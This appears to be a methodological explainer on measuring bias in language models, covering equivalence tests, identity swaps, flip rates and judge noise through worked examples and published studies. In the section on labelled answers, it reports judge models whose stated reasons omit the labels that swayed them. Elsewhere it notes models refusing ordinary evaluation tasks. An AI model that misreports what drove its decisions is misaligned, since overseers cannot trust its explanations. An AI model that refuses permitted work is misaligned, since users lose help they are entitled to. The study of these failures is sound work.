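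For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, the researcher needs a generalised version of this regression. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, argues for using it in AI evaluation (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

A test may include too few models for a mixed regression. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), a study of how language models vote in Swiss referendums, did not fit one because eight models were too few to estimate how much models vary. One alternative is to give each model its own fixed term, but the conclusions then apply only to the models tested.

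### Why "no significant change" does not mean "stable"

In the worked example, the bias fell by 1.1 points in total. Suppose the change within a pair has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 200 pairs, the standard error is 10/√200, or 0.71. The ordinary test divides the drop by this standard error, which gives 1.56 and a p-value of about 0.12, so the change is not significant. This is not evidence that the bias is stable, because a high p-value can also result from testing too few articles. With only 20 pairs and the same average drop, the p-value would rise to about 0.63, even though the smaller study would provide less evidence about whether the bias changed.

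A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*). Researchers often confuse the two. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and in almost all of them the researchers had based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

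No test can show that a change is exactly zero. An equivalence test can show that it is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a drop as large as the margin, and the other tries to rule out a rise as large as the margin. With an average drop D, a margin m and a standard deviation s, the two statistics are:

(D − m) / (s/√n) and (D + m) / (s/√n)

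With a margin of 3 points, the invented example gives:

| | 200 pairs | 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.71 | 2.24 |
| Test against a drop of 3 | −2.69 (must be below −1.65) | −0.85 (must be below −1.73) |
| Test against a rise of 3 | 5.80 (must be above 1.65) | 1.83 (must be above 1.73) |
| 90% interval for the drop | −0.1 to 2.3 | −2.8 to 5.0 |
| Conclusion | Equivalent | Undecided |

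The 90% interval is a simpler way to get the same answer. The scores are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error. With 200 pairs, the researcher can say that the bias changed by less than 3 points. With 20 pairs, the data are consistent with no change, but also with a drop of 5 points, more than half of the original bias.

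A change can also be both statistically significant and negligible. With 2,000 pairs, the interval for the drop would run from 0.7 to 1.5, which is above zero but below the margin.

#### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, and 3 points is a wide one here. It is more than a third of the full-text score of 8.0, so a researcher could declare the scores equivalent even though the edits had removed a substantial part of the bias. With 200 pairs, the data are still consistent with a drop of 2.3 points, or 28% of the full-text score.

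A stricter margin requires much more data. If the edits don't change the bias score, Lakens's formula gives about 96 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points, and about 860 for equivalence within 1 point. If the true drop is 1.1 points, the 3-point margin requires about 170 pairs, and no number of pairs would give an 80% chance at the 1-point margin, because the true difference is larger than the margin.

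The best margins are based on something outside the data, such as the smallest change that would alter who gets an interview. *Relative Bias* (2025) instead bases its margin on the ordinary variation among a group of comparison models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original and found that none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

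If there is no natural margin, researchers can report the narrowest one that the data support and let readers judge whether it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. In the worked example, the narrowest margin is 2.3 points with 200 pairs and 5.0 points with 20.

Equivalence tests are also useful for checking the edited texts. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, human raters compared the quality of original and altered answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal. They rated 250 pairs for each of two kinds of alteration, and every average rating was within 0.06 of 3. Ordinary tests found no significant difference, and all eight comparisons also passed equivalence tests with a margin of 0.30.

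### Why the order of removal matters

The drop at each step depends on what the researcher has already removed. The following invented scores come from a two-by-two design, which combines names kept or masked with loaded or neutral wording:

| | Loaded wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Names and parties kept | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Names and parties masked | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Two researchers can start with the same articles and end at the same bias score, yet draw different conclusions because they made the changes in a different order. One who masks the names first sees the score fall from 8.0 to 4.0 and then sees no change from neutral wording, and would naturally conclude that only names matter. One who rewords first sees the score fall by 3.0, then by another 1.0 when the names are masked, and concludes that wording matters most.

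In this example, loaded words hurt the Harbour Party only when the model can see which party the article is about. The two-by-two design reveals this because it includes all four combinations:

8.0 = 4.0 (left with both removed) + 1.0 (names alone) + 0.0 (wording alone) + 3.0 (names and wording together)

The joint effect is the difference between the two drops from rewording: (8.0 − 5.0) − (4.0 − 4.0) = 3.0. Averaging over the two orders instead attributes 2.5 points to masking and 1.5 to rewording. But that splits the joint effect evenly by convention and hides the most interesting finding, that the model penalises harsh words selectively.

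The sequence from full text to neutralised facts follows only one route through such a table, and it may understate the effect of wording because it masks names early. In the regression, the joint effect is a three-way interaction between group, names and wording, and estimating it usually takes more data than estimating a single drop. The 0.0 for wording alone also needs an equivalence test. *Interaction effect*, a guide to analysing designs of this kind, points out that a non-significant comparison in one row does not show that the effect is absent there.

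### Opposite changes behind a stable average

An average can stay the same while individual scores change a lot. In the worked example, the changes average 1.1 points but have a standard deviation of 10. If the changes follow a bell curve, the gap shrinks by more than 10 points in about 37 of the 200 pairs and grows by more than 10 in about 27. So nearly a third of the pairs change by more than the whole bias score, even though the scores pass the equivalence test.

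Something similar happens when developers compress models to save memory. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 sets of bias questions. On one set, 21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Within a single model, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. Answers that the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

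Researchers should look at the spread of the changes in score between versions, and at subgroups such as male and female council leaders. They also need to know how much of the spread is random. Suppose the changes between versions have a standard deviation of 10, and running the full text twice produces changes with a standard deviation of 8. Variances add, so the edits account for a standard deviation of √(10² − 8²) = 6, and the rest of the spread would have appeared without any editing.

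Measures that ignore direction keep opposite biases from cancelling out, but they are positive even when there is no bias. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests that would shift power, compares refusals in eight languages by subtracting the lowest refusal rate from the highest. Chance alone would produce a gap, so *PowerBench* shuffles the eight verdicts for each prompt among the languages and recalculates the range to see how large it would be without bias. The same check works for the range of bias scores across the four formats, which is 1.1 points in the worked example.

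### Noise from reruns, prompts and judges

A model may give the same article 62 on one run and 68 on the next. Repeated runs reduce this noise but do not add new articles. If the researcher runs all 200 pairs ten times and treats the results as 2,000 pairs, the standard error appears to fall from 0.71 to 0.22. Averaging the runs for each pair first avoids this error. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to about two billion data points. Its statistical tests use one average for each entity, such as a person or organisation, instead of every individual score. With the rerun noise assumed above, averaging ten runs would reduce the standard deviation of the changes from 10 to about 6.5, and no number of reruns could bring it below 6.

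The wording of the instructions and the choice of judge can affect scores more than reruns do. A *judge* is a model that turns another model's free text into a score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judges to rate the safety of 141 chatbot responses, with several versions of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for 16.7%, and differences in how the instructions affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

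More data can make this problem worse. In Messing's analysis of votes between pairs of chatbot answers, a 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that one combination. For the safety ratings, using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Keeping the three judges but using five prompts and eight reruns cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single prompt and judge.

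A judge that rates every answer too high by the same amount leaves the bias score unchanged, just as a uniform effect of layout does. A judge can distort the comparison if its errors depend on the combination of group and format. Suppose the tested model writes a paragraph about each council leader, and a judge rates how favourable it is. After reading the full text, the model may repeat "caved in" from the article, and the judge may rate the paragraph lower because of the phrase. The neutralised facts don't contain the phrase, so the gap shrinks, but the drop may reflect the judge's sensitivity to wording rather than the tested model's. Asking the tested model for a number removes the need for a judge. Otherwise the researcher needs several judges and a sample of human ratings.

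The program that extracts a model's answers can also affect the result. Singh rescored the same model's outputs on a mathematics test, changing only the rule for extracting final answers, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

#### When messy text creates apparent bias

Typos can make a judge find bias in a text it previously considered neutral. Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), using 3,822 short responses to questions that invite a stereotype. For example, after reading that one of two named employees was exhausted by noon, a model had to say who lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each response pointed to one person, to the other or to neither. They then judged the same responses with typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation or a mixture of these.

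With typos in roughly a quarter of the words, the results were:

| Judge | Neutral became biased | Biased became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

About 11% of the neutral verdicts from Llama, a small model from 2024, became biased, while only 0.1% of its biased verdicts became neutral, so the imbalance is not just a result of Llama having more neutral responses to begin with. For GPT-5.4, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 3,822 responses came from only 42 questions with different names inserted, so Ryu and colleagues also counted by question. With all three kinds of noise combined, Llama's new biased verdicts outnumbered its new neutral ones on 41 of the 42 questions.

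Ryu and colleagues counted a response as biased if the judge decided that it picked one of the two people. They did not check whether that was the person the stereotype would target. The result still matters for comparing formats, because extraction usually corrects spelling and punctuation. If one group's posts contain more typos than another's, the gap may shrink simply because the text is cleaner. A researcher can test for this by correcting only the typos in the full text.

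This experiment also shows that the order of changes can matter. The researchers had to apply informal spelling before typos, because a misspelled "you" would no longer match the rule that changes "you" to "u". Together, the three kinds of noise altered 47% of the words and symbols, less than the 69% total of their separate rates, because later changes often affected text that earlier ones had already altered.

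#### When the question contains the slant

The prompt around a text can introduce its own slant. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of writing prompts that measure a model's political stance. Templated prompts put a fixed phrase into sentences such as "What is your opinion on X?" Synthetic prompts were complete requests that a language model wrote from detailed instructions and examples of real requests. Each set had 2,700 prompts on six topics. The prompts asked for information, opinions or help with writing, and the user was either neutral or took a side. Three judges from different developers scored each response from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral.

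When the user was supposed to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's average position was 0.48 points from the centre with templated prompts and 0.07 with synthetic ones. Templated prompts gave the more extreme result in 14 of 18 combinations of topic and task (p = 0.001). The largest differences were on climate change and the war in Ukraine. When asked for information about climate change, the model leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templated prompts and 0.39 with synthetic ones.

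Chalkidis traces the difference to the inserted phrases. The supposedly neutral phrase for Ukraine was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", which suggests who is at fault. So the templates changed what the question implied as well as its style. When the user took a side, the two methods still differed by 0.41 points on average, but in no consistent direction. The judges agreed closely with one another, although Chalkidis did not compare their ratings of the responses with human ratings.

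The instructions should be identical across input formats and free of assumptions. A question such as "How badly did the leader handle the closure?" could lower every rating, and could lower them more for a party the model is already biased against. Testing several neutral wordings shows whether the drop in bias between formats depends on one particular wording.

### Different instruments can disagree

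Barmettler's study shows how much a political bias score can depend on the task. Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Nine models also voted on 48 real referendums after reading the official booklets, but the comparison left one out because it refused so often. Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and calculated, for each model, the correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with that party. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right.

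The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and it rose for all eight models (p = 0.008). Most models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with centrist or centre-right parties on the referendums. This shift may reflect a tendency to vote no rather than more conservative views, because left-wing parties more often recommend a yes vote and a model that rejects most changes will disagree with them. Grok voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral on 83%, both at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. The questionnaire also had four possible answers and the referendums only two, although Barmettler argues that this could not reverse the correlation's sign.

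The referendum texts came in three lengths: a summary, a summary with background, and the full booklet with arguments for and against. Depending on the model, 81% to 96% of the votes were the same in all three. Grok was the main exception, voting yes on 6% of the summaries and 25% of the full booklets, though this difference rests on only seven changed votes. The amount of text therefore mattered much less than the switch from questionnaire to referendum. But the longer versions also added facts and arguments, so this isn't a test of wording alone. A fair comparison of input formats has to use the same task, answer scale and set of cases for every format.

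### Counting changed decisions

A simpler method is to change a feature that should not matter and count how many decisions change. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, call their version ICE-Guard. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten areas, including hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice. Each case has a twin that differs in one of three ways: a person's name or demographic details ("James Smith" or "Jamal Washington"), the prestige of a source (Harvard or a community college), or the framing of the same fact (95% survived or 5% died). The model decides both cases, and the flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decisions differ:

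flip rate = (number of pairs with different decisions) / (number of pairs)

Basu and Chakraborty estimated how many decisions would change after any small edit by using 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. The decision flipped in about 5% of these pairs. A second check replaces random words in the same part of the text 20 times and compares the resulting flips with those from the deliberate swap.

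Across eleven models, the average flip rate was 5.8% for prestige, 5.0% for framing and 2.2% for demographic details. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that prestige and framing matter more than demographics, but the baseline is 5%, so the averages are little evidence that any of the three has an effect. The clear effects are in particular areas, such as finance, where 22.6% of investment recommendations changed with the prestige of the source and 20.4% with the framing. Each of these two figures comes from about 110 pairs pooled across the models.

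A flip rate, unlike a bias score, doesn't show which group the changed decisions favour. If changing the name alters six decisions in 100, the flip rate is 6%. The bias score is zero if those changes split evenly between the groups, and six percentage points if they all go against the same group. A study of input formats should report both measures. It should also use harmless paraphrases as its control, because neutral rewording changes far more than one synonym.

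Basu and Chakraborty also tried a remedy that resembles extracting facts. The model filled in a form with details such as a credit score, and a fixed set of rules then determined the decision. Flip rates fell for seven of nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 5.3% to 0.2%. For GPT-5.2 they rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it filled in the forms inconsistently. However, this remedy changes how the decision is made as well as the input format. A name cannot affect rules that use only a credit score, so the lower flip rates do not show that the models' own decisions would be more consistent from the facts alone.

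## Bias triggered by names, group labels and stated sources

A model that gives one group lower scores may be reacting only to a name, a country or a stated author. This is the easiest kind of bias to test for, because a researcher can change only those words.

### How an identity swap works

For the news item about the Mill Lane pool, a test for party bias has five steps:

1. Find every word that gives the party away. Here that is "Harbour Party", but in a real article it would probably include the name of the council.
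2. Choose a replacement of the same kind, such as a rival party of similar size. "A scandal-hit party" would not do, because it adds information.
3. Change only those words, and have the model score the two versions in separate conversations so that it cannot compare them.
4. Subtract the scores in the same direction every time, and average the differences over many articles.
5. Repeat this with articles about the rival party, so that every article appears under both labels.

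Masking the identity measures something slightly different from swapping it, because it compares a label with no label rather than with another label. Suppose the leader in the pool item scores 62 out of 100 under the Harbour Party's name, 66 under the rival's and 65 with the party masked. The swap shows a 4-point difference between the two labels. The masked version also shows that the Harbour Party label lowers the leader's score by 3 points and the rival label raises it by 1.

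Over a set of articles, masking and swapping should agree if each label moves every score by a fixed amount and the masked text doesn't reveal the party. The effect of the labels is then the drop in the bias score after masking, B(full) − B(filtered). In practice, a label often affects the scores for only some content, and models can infer what is behind a mask. Leftover clues also distort the result of a swap. If the researcher renames Amina Yusuf "Emma Clarke" to test for religious bias but leaves in the Ramadan fast, the text contains an unusual combination, which may itself affect the score.

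### Naming the author of a statement

The largest experiment on stated sources comes from the University of Zurich. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) each write 50 short opinion statements on each of 24 topics, including lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. The prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the USA, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025 as *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*.

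When no source was given, the models' average agreement with the statements was generally above 90%. This figure doesn't measure how often the models agreed with one another. The university's press page, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports this level of agreement for all topics, but on Taiwan's sovereignty several averages were below 80%, and DeepSeek's average for the statements by Grok 2 was only 56%. Models had also written all the statements, which likely raised the ratings. Supporting Spitale's conclusion on the press page that "there is no LLM war of ideologies" would require a test with statements from opposing sides.

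Ratings fell when the prompt attributed the same statements to a person from China. The effect was largest for politics and international relations, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza:

| Model | Change in agreement, "a person from China" against no source |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

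Averaged over all 24 topics, DeepSeek's drop was 6.2 points, the largest of the four, but results differed widely between topics. The Chinese label had no visible effect on statements about the environment, and it raised DeepSeek's ratings of statements about Gaza by 1.2 points.

The models' explanations suggest that their ratings fell because the statement did not fit the author's stated country. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 lowered its rating of a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", explaining that the proposal did not match the American system.

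Germani and Spitale argue that the models' ratings depended on how well a statement fitted the views expected of its author, and that the effect is not simple hostility to Chinese people. A direct test would be to take statements that follow Chinese government policy and attribute them to a Chinese author. If Germani and Spitale are right, the label should raise the ratings. Either way, the bias is a problem for anyone who uses such a model to grade essays or moderate posts, since a Chinese dissident would get lower marks than anyone else for the same argument.

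The press page also reports that models rate statements higher when they are attributed to people rather than to other language models, but the differences are small. Compared with giving no source, attributing a statement to a language model lowered three models' ratings by 0.3 to 0.9 points and raised o3-mini's by 0.6. The University of Zurich page recommends running each evaluation twice, with and without the source.

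### Labels attached to competing answers

A single added sentence can also sway models that compare answers. Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judge models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", then repeated the comparison with the labels swapped. The labels were invented and unrelated to who wrote the texts.

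*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), a smaller study by some of the same researchers, shows the measure most clearly. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. This 30-point shift has a direction, as a bias score does, and it favours the answer labelled 2025.

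Across the six judges in the larger study, the shifts were:

| Label favoured if the shift is positive | Factual answers | Stories | Highest rate at which any judge mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educated over uneducated author | 14 to 51 | 8 to 74 | 76% |
| 2025 over 1950 | 13 to 37 | 9 to 71 | 57% |
| Human over language model | 6 to 21 | 7 to 45 | 2% |
| Old over young author | 7 to 21 | 7 to 31 | 8% |
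| Black over White author | −3 to 5 | 0 to 8 | 46% |
| Male over female author | −5 to 4 | −6 to 2 | 0% |

Education and date had large effects, while gender and ethnicity had little or none. A hiring or grading audit that tested only gender and ethnicity would have passed all six judges. Marioriyad and colleagues describe the judges as neutral on ethnicity, which slightly overstates the result. On the stories, five of the six slightly favoured the Black author and none favoured the White one, and 100 pairs are too few to rule out a small preference.

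The researchers treat all six kinds of label as irrelevant to quality. This is debatable for dates on factual answers, because an explanation from 1950 may well be out of date and a judge can't check every claim. The same preference is harder to defend in fiction, where Claude 3 Haiku had a shift of 71 points.

The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice, but these reasons were a poor guide to what had influenced them. When judging stories, Qwen3-235B shifted 74 points towards "educated" authors but mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations. On factual answers, by contrast, it mentioned the author's ethnicity 46% of the time, although exchanging the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. In *The Silent Judge*, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash ever mentioned a label. An auditor who only reads explanations will therefore miss most of this bias, and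 may suspect a label that made no difference. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to current models.

A news outlet's name can similarly influence what a model cites. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues found that models consistently tended to cite left-leaning sources, a tendency the researchers attribute more to the media source than to the content.

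### Countries in a conflict

Countries are harder to swap than authors, because an account of a war contains many details specific to one side. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 historical events involving two of the USA, the UK, the USSR and China. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and a statement of each country's view. The models had to choose one view, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong or misleading.

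The first version of the prompt gave the two views without labels, the second labelled each view with the country that held it, and the third swapped those labels. The effect of adding correct labels varied a great deal. On events between the USA and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view in 81% of its answers without labels and 71% with them. For the Russian model GigaChat-Max, the figure fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly switched to calling both views equally correct. Hiding the labels, which is meant to reduce bias, therefore made GigaChat-Max's preference for the American view much stronger. A model's answers may appear more balanced when the prompt shows that a question is about two rival powers.

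Exchanging the labels had a more consistent effect. On the same events, the models called both views wrong or misleading this often:

| Model | No labels | Correct labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 26% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0% | 0% | 14% |

This apparent sensitivity to country names may partly reflect a flaw in the test. The researchers swapped the labels without changing the views, and the views could name the country. For example, the American view of the Greek Civil War begins "The United States provided crucial support to the Greek government". Under a Soviet label, this becomes a Soviet statement praising American policy, which a careful historian might also reject. Because the views could name the country, the version without labels was not really anonymous either. The results for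 this pair of countries rest on only 14 events, which each model judged three times.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, avoided the clash by inventing the events. They wrote 61 scenarios of possible international crimes, with blanks for the attacking country and its target. The scenarios are all set in the future, in towns with generic names such as "Eastville". The researchers filled the blanks with a pair of countries, such as Russia and Ukraine, and then swapped the two. Seven models classified the crime, rated its severity and argued the case for each side, which gave 5,600 pairs of responses.

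Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each pair for unequal treatment, giving 0 to 3 points for differences in each of five areas, for a total of 0 to 15: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards and the assignment of responsibility. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the scores mean little without controls. One set of control pairs used fictional countries and another used countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

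All seven models treated real rivals less evenly than the control pairs, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). The researchers also tested rewording the opening sentence while keeping the countries the same. Swapping rival countries produced 1.24 points more unevenness than rewording alone, and swapping control countries produced 0.57 points more. Total scores for rival countries ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, so most of the total was ordinary inconsistency and a smaller part came from the countries' names.

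Much of the unevenness in the Qwen models came from rejecting the story's premise for one country but not for its rival. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the rival pairs, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Without the pairs in which it rejected a premise, its score falls from 4.96 to 3.27. The Qwen models were also more even when told to accept the premise. They may rate one country's attack as more plausible than the reverse, which is still unequal treatment but has a different cause from judging the same act more harshly. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score, partly because it often refused both versions.

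The judge could itself be biased about these countries, so Abboud and colleagues had it score a subset again with the names hidden. The scores for real rivals fell by only 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. But the total, like a flip rate, doesn't show which country a model favours.

### Parents in a custody dispute

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study of Czech family law, described a divorcing couple as Adam and Eve in one version and as Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. One parent had one of nine problems: depression, intravenous drug use, heavy drinking, hidden debts, excessive gaming, violence towards the children, violence towards the other parent, control over the children's social contacts, or moving the children to Prague without consent. Four models proposed how the parents should divide their time with the children,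 with 20 runs for each combination. Of the 2,880 runs, 2,494 gave a usable answer.

The table shows how much more of the children's time the models gave to the second parent than to the first when each had the same problem, in percentage points averaged over all nine:

| Model | Eve − Adam | Parent2 − Parent1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.0 | −1.1 |
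| Llama 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Eve took the parental leave, earns less than Adam and comes second in the text, so the gap between them reflects these circumstances as well as their names. Parent2 has the same circumstances as Eve, and the gap in the second column reflects only those circumstances and whatever the model guesses from them. The difference between the columns is therefore the effect of the names, which is about 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and nothing for Llama 3.3.

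Even Claude's 15 points are uncertain. When Eve was violent towards Adam, Claude gave her 68% of the children's time on average, but it gave Parent2 30% in the same situation. When Eve repeatedly hurt the children, she got 67% and Parent2 got 3%. This could be extreme favouritism towards mothers or an error in recording the answers, since a 30:70 split becomes 70:30 if read in the wrong order. The researchers generally did not keep the models' original answers, which would have shown which it was. They also ran no significance tests and present the results as descriptive.

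Masking the names narrowed the gap between the parents after the move to Prague but didn't remove it. With names, Claude gave Eve 41 points more of the children's time than Adam, and without names it still gave Parent2 31 points more than Parent1. For Gemini the gap fell from 41 points to 23. The models may have worked out from the parental leave and the lower income that Parent2 was the mother, or they may have favoured the parent who had done more of the childcare, which a court might also consider. Masking the names can't show which explanation is right.

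### What filtering misses

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, trained several models to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They used a program to replace names with tags, so that "Kharkiv" became LOCATION, and trained the models again on the masked cases. On a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, most models' scores barely changed, with one going from 80.5 to 80.2 and another from 79.5 to 78.9. The best model, HIER-BERT, fell from 82.0 to 80.1, which the researchers took as a sign of bias.

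Accuracy is the wrong measure of whether names bias a model. A model can be equally accurate with and without names and still treat applicants from two countries differently. It can also lose accuracy without names because they carry legitimate information, for instance when the same prison appears in several cases. A model retrained on masked text can also learn other clues to the same identity. A study of an existing model should therefore mask the text only during testing and compare the gap between groups with and without masking.

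If the gap shrinks after masking, and harmless edits of similar size leave it unchanged, the model was using the masked words in those texts. The drop does not explain why. DeepSeek seems to have marked down Chinese authors for holding unexpected views, while Qwen seems to have found some attacks implausible. The remaining gap may also still be unfair.

A gap that stays the same is harder to interpret, because the model may have recovered the identity from the facts. A school can reveal a religion, a neighbourhood can suggest an ethnic group, and "the finance minister" with a date identifies one person. Deleting these details would hide the identity better, but they are often relevant to the decision. An employer wants to know where an applicant studied, and a court needs to know who looked after the children.

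Even when a model can guess the identity, its scores may not depend on it. The models in Chen and Xiao's résumé study usually guessed it and still gave nearly equal scores. To find out whether a clue affects the score, the researcher has to change the clue as well as the name. In the custody case, this means adding versions in which Adam took the parental leave and earns less. If the parent who took the leave gets more time whatever their name, the model is responding to the childcare. If Eve gets more time in every version, it is responding to her name. If the leave helps Eve but not Adam, the effect of the leave depends on the name, and masking the names alone would not reveal this.

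## Bias triggered by wording, dialect and tone

A text still has a style after every name is masked, and models may react to the style too. Researchers test for this by changing the style while trying to keep the names and facts the same.

### Requests in women's and men's styles

Studies of English have found that women use more hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and expressive adjectives ("lovely") than men, and more often write "we" instead of "I". Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested whether chatbots answer requests differently when they contain these features. They took 427 real requests from chatbot logs (200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters). GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once in a women's style with more of these features and once in a men's style with fewer. One men's-style request reads "Compose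 an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team". The women's-style version reads "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team".

Four models from 2024 or earlier answered both versions. For emails and job applications, the women's-style requests generally got answers with shorter words and a lower reading level. GPT-4's emails were also less formal, scoring 60.2 against 63.1 on a standard scale. The paper describes the answers as shorter too, but word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. Resignation letters showed few differences, perhaps because there were only 27.

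Van Koevering and Field then added "Sign off as" and a common woman's or man's name to each request. Averaging their figures for GPT-4 gives these differences:

| | Women's style − men's style | Woman's name − man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Emails: reading ease (higher is easier) | +1.7 | −1.0 |
| Emails: school grade needed to read them | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Emails: length in words | −11 (not significant) | −8 |
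| Job applications: reading ease | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| Job applications: school grade needed | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Job applications: length in words | 0 | −2 |

None of the name differences was significant. For job applications, style clearly mattered more than names. The evidence is weaker for emails, where changing the name shifted reading ease more than half as much as changing the style did, in the opposite direction, and the researchers ran no equivalence test. The effects of style are also small, at less than half a school grade, although Van Koevering and Field call them large.

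Three people compared 60 of the rewrites with the original requests to check that the task had stayed the same. For 57 of them (95%), a majority judged that it had, counting "somewhat similar" as the same. Some of the published examples still differ in content. A student's request for help writing an email to a professor became, in the women's style, a request to "guide me on how to write an email". A request for a sailing instructor's cover letter was rewritten to mention "her passion for the water", which adds an instruction and reveals the instructor's gender. Raters also found the women's-style requests less realistic, scoring them 3.35 out of 5, against 4.33 for the men's style and 4.37 for real requests, so the models may partly have been reacting to odd prompts.

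#### Are the models only copying the user's style?

Van Koevering and Field ran two tests of this on GPT-4. In the first, they checked how well each property of a request, such as its formality, predicted the same property of the answer. The best predictor, the number of different words in requests for job applications, explained 34% of the variation between answers, and most explained far less. In the second, they found that the hedges and similar features that had carried over into the answers accounted for only part of the difference in complexity, and only on a few measures.

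The first test can't rule out copying, because much of the variation between answers comes from people asking for different things. If copying made every answer to a women's-style request three points less formal, and answers otherwise varied with a standard deviation of seven points, copying would explain the entire gap between the styles but only about 4% of the variation. The politeness results are better evidence against copying. Polite phrases were 7 to 60 times as frequent in the women's-style requests, yet the answers were not significantly more polite.

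Some of the plainer language may also come from the chat text around the document. The answer to "Let's compose an email together" begins "I'd be happy to help you compose an email" before giving a draft. If the measures included such openings, they would overstate the difference between the emails themselves.

It is also unclear whether the plainer answers are worse. GPT-4 judged which author seemed more competent in 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters that it had written itself. It chose the men's-style version 25 times and the women's-style version 11 times, with 67 ties and two unusable answers.

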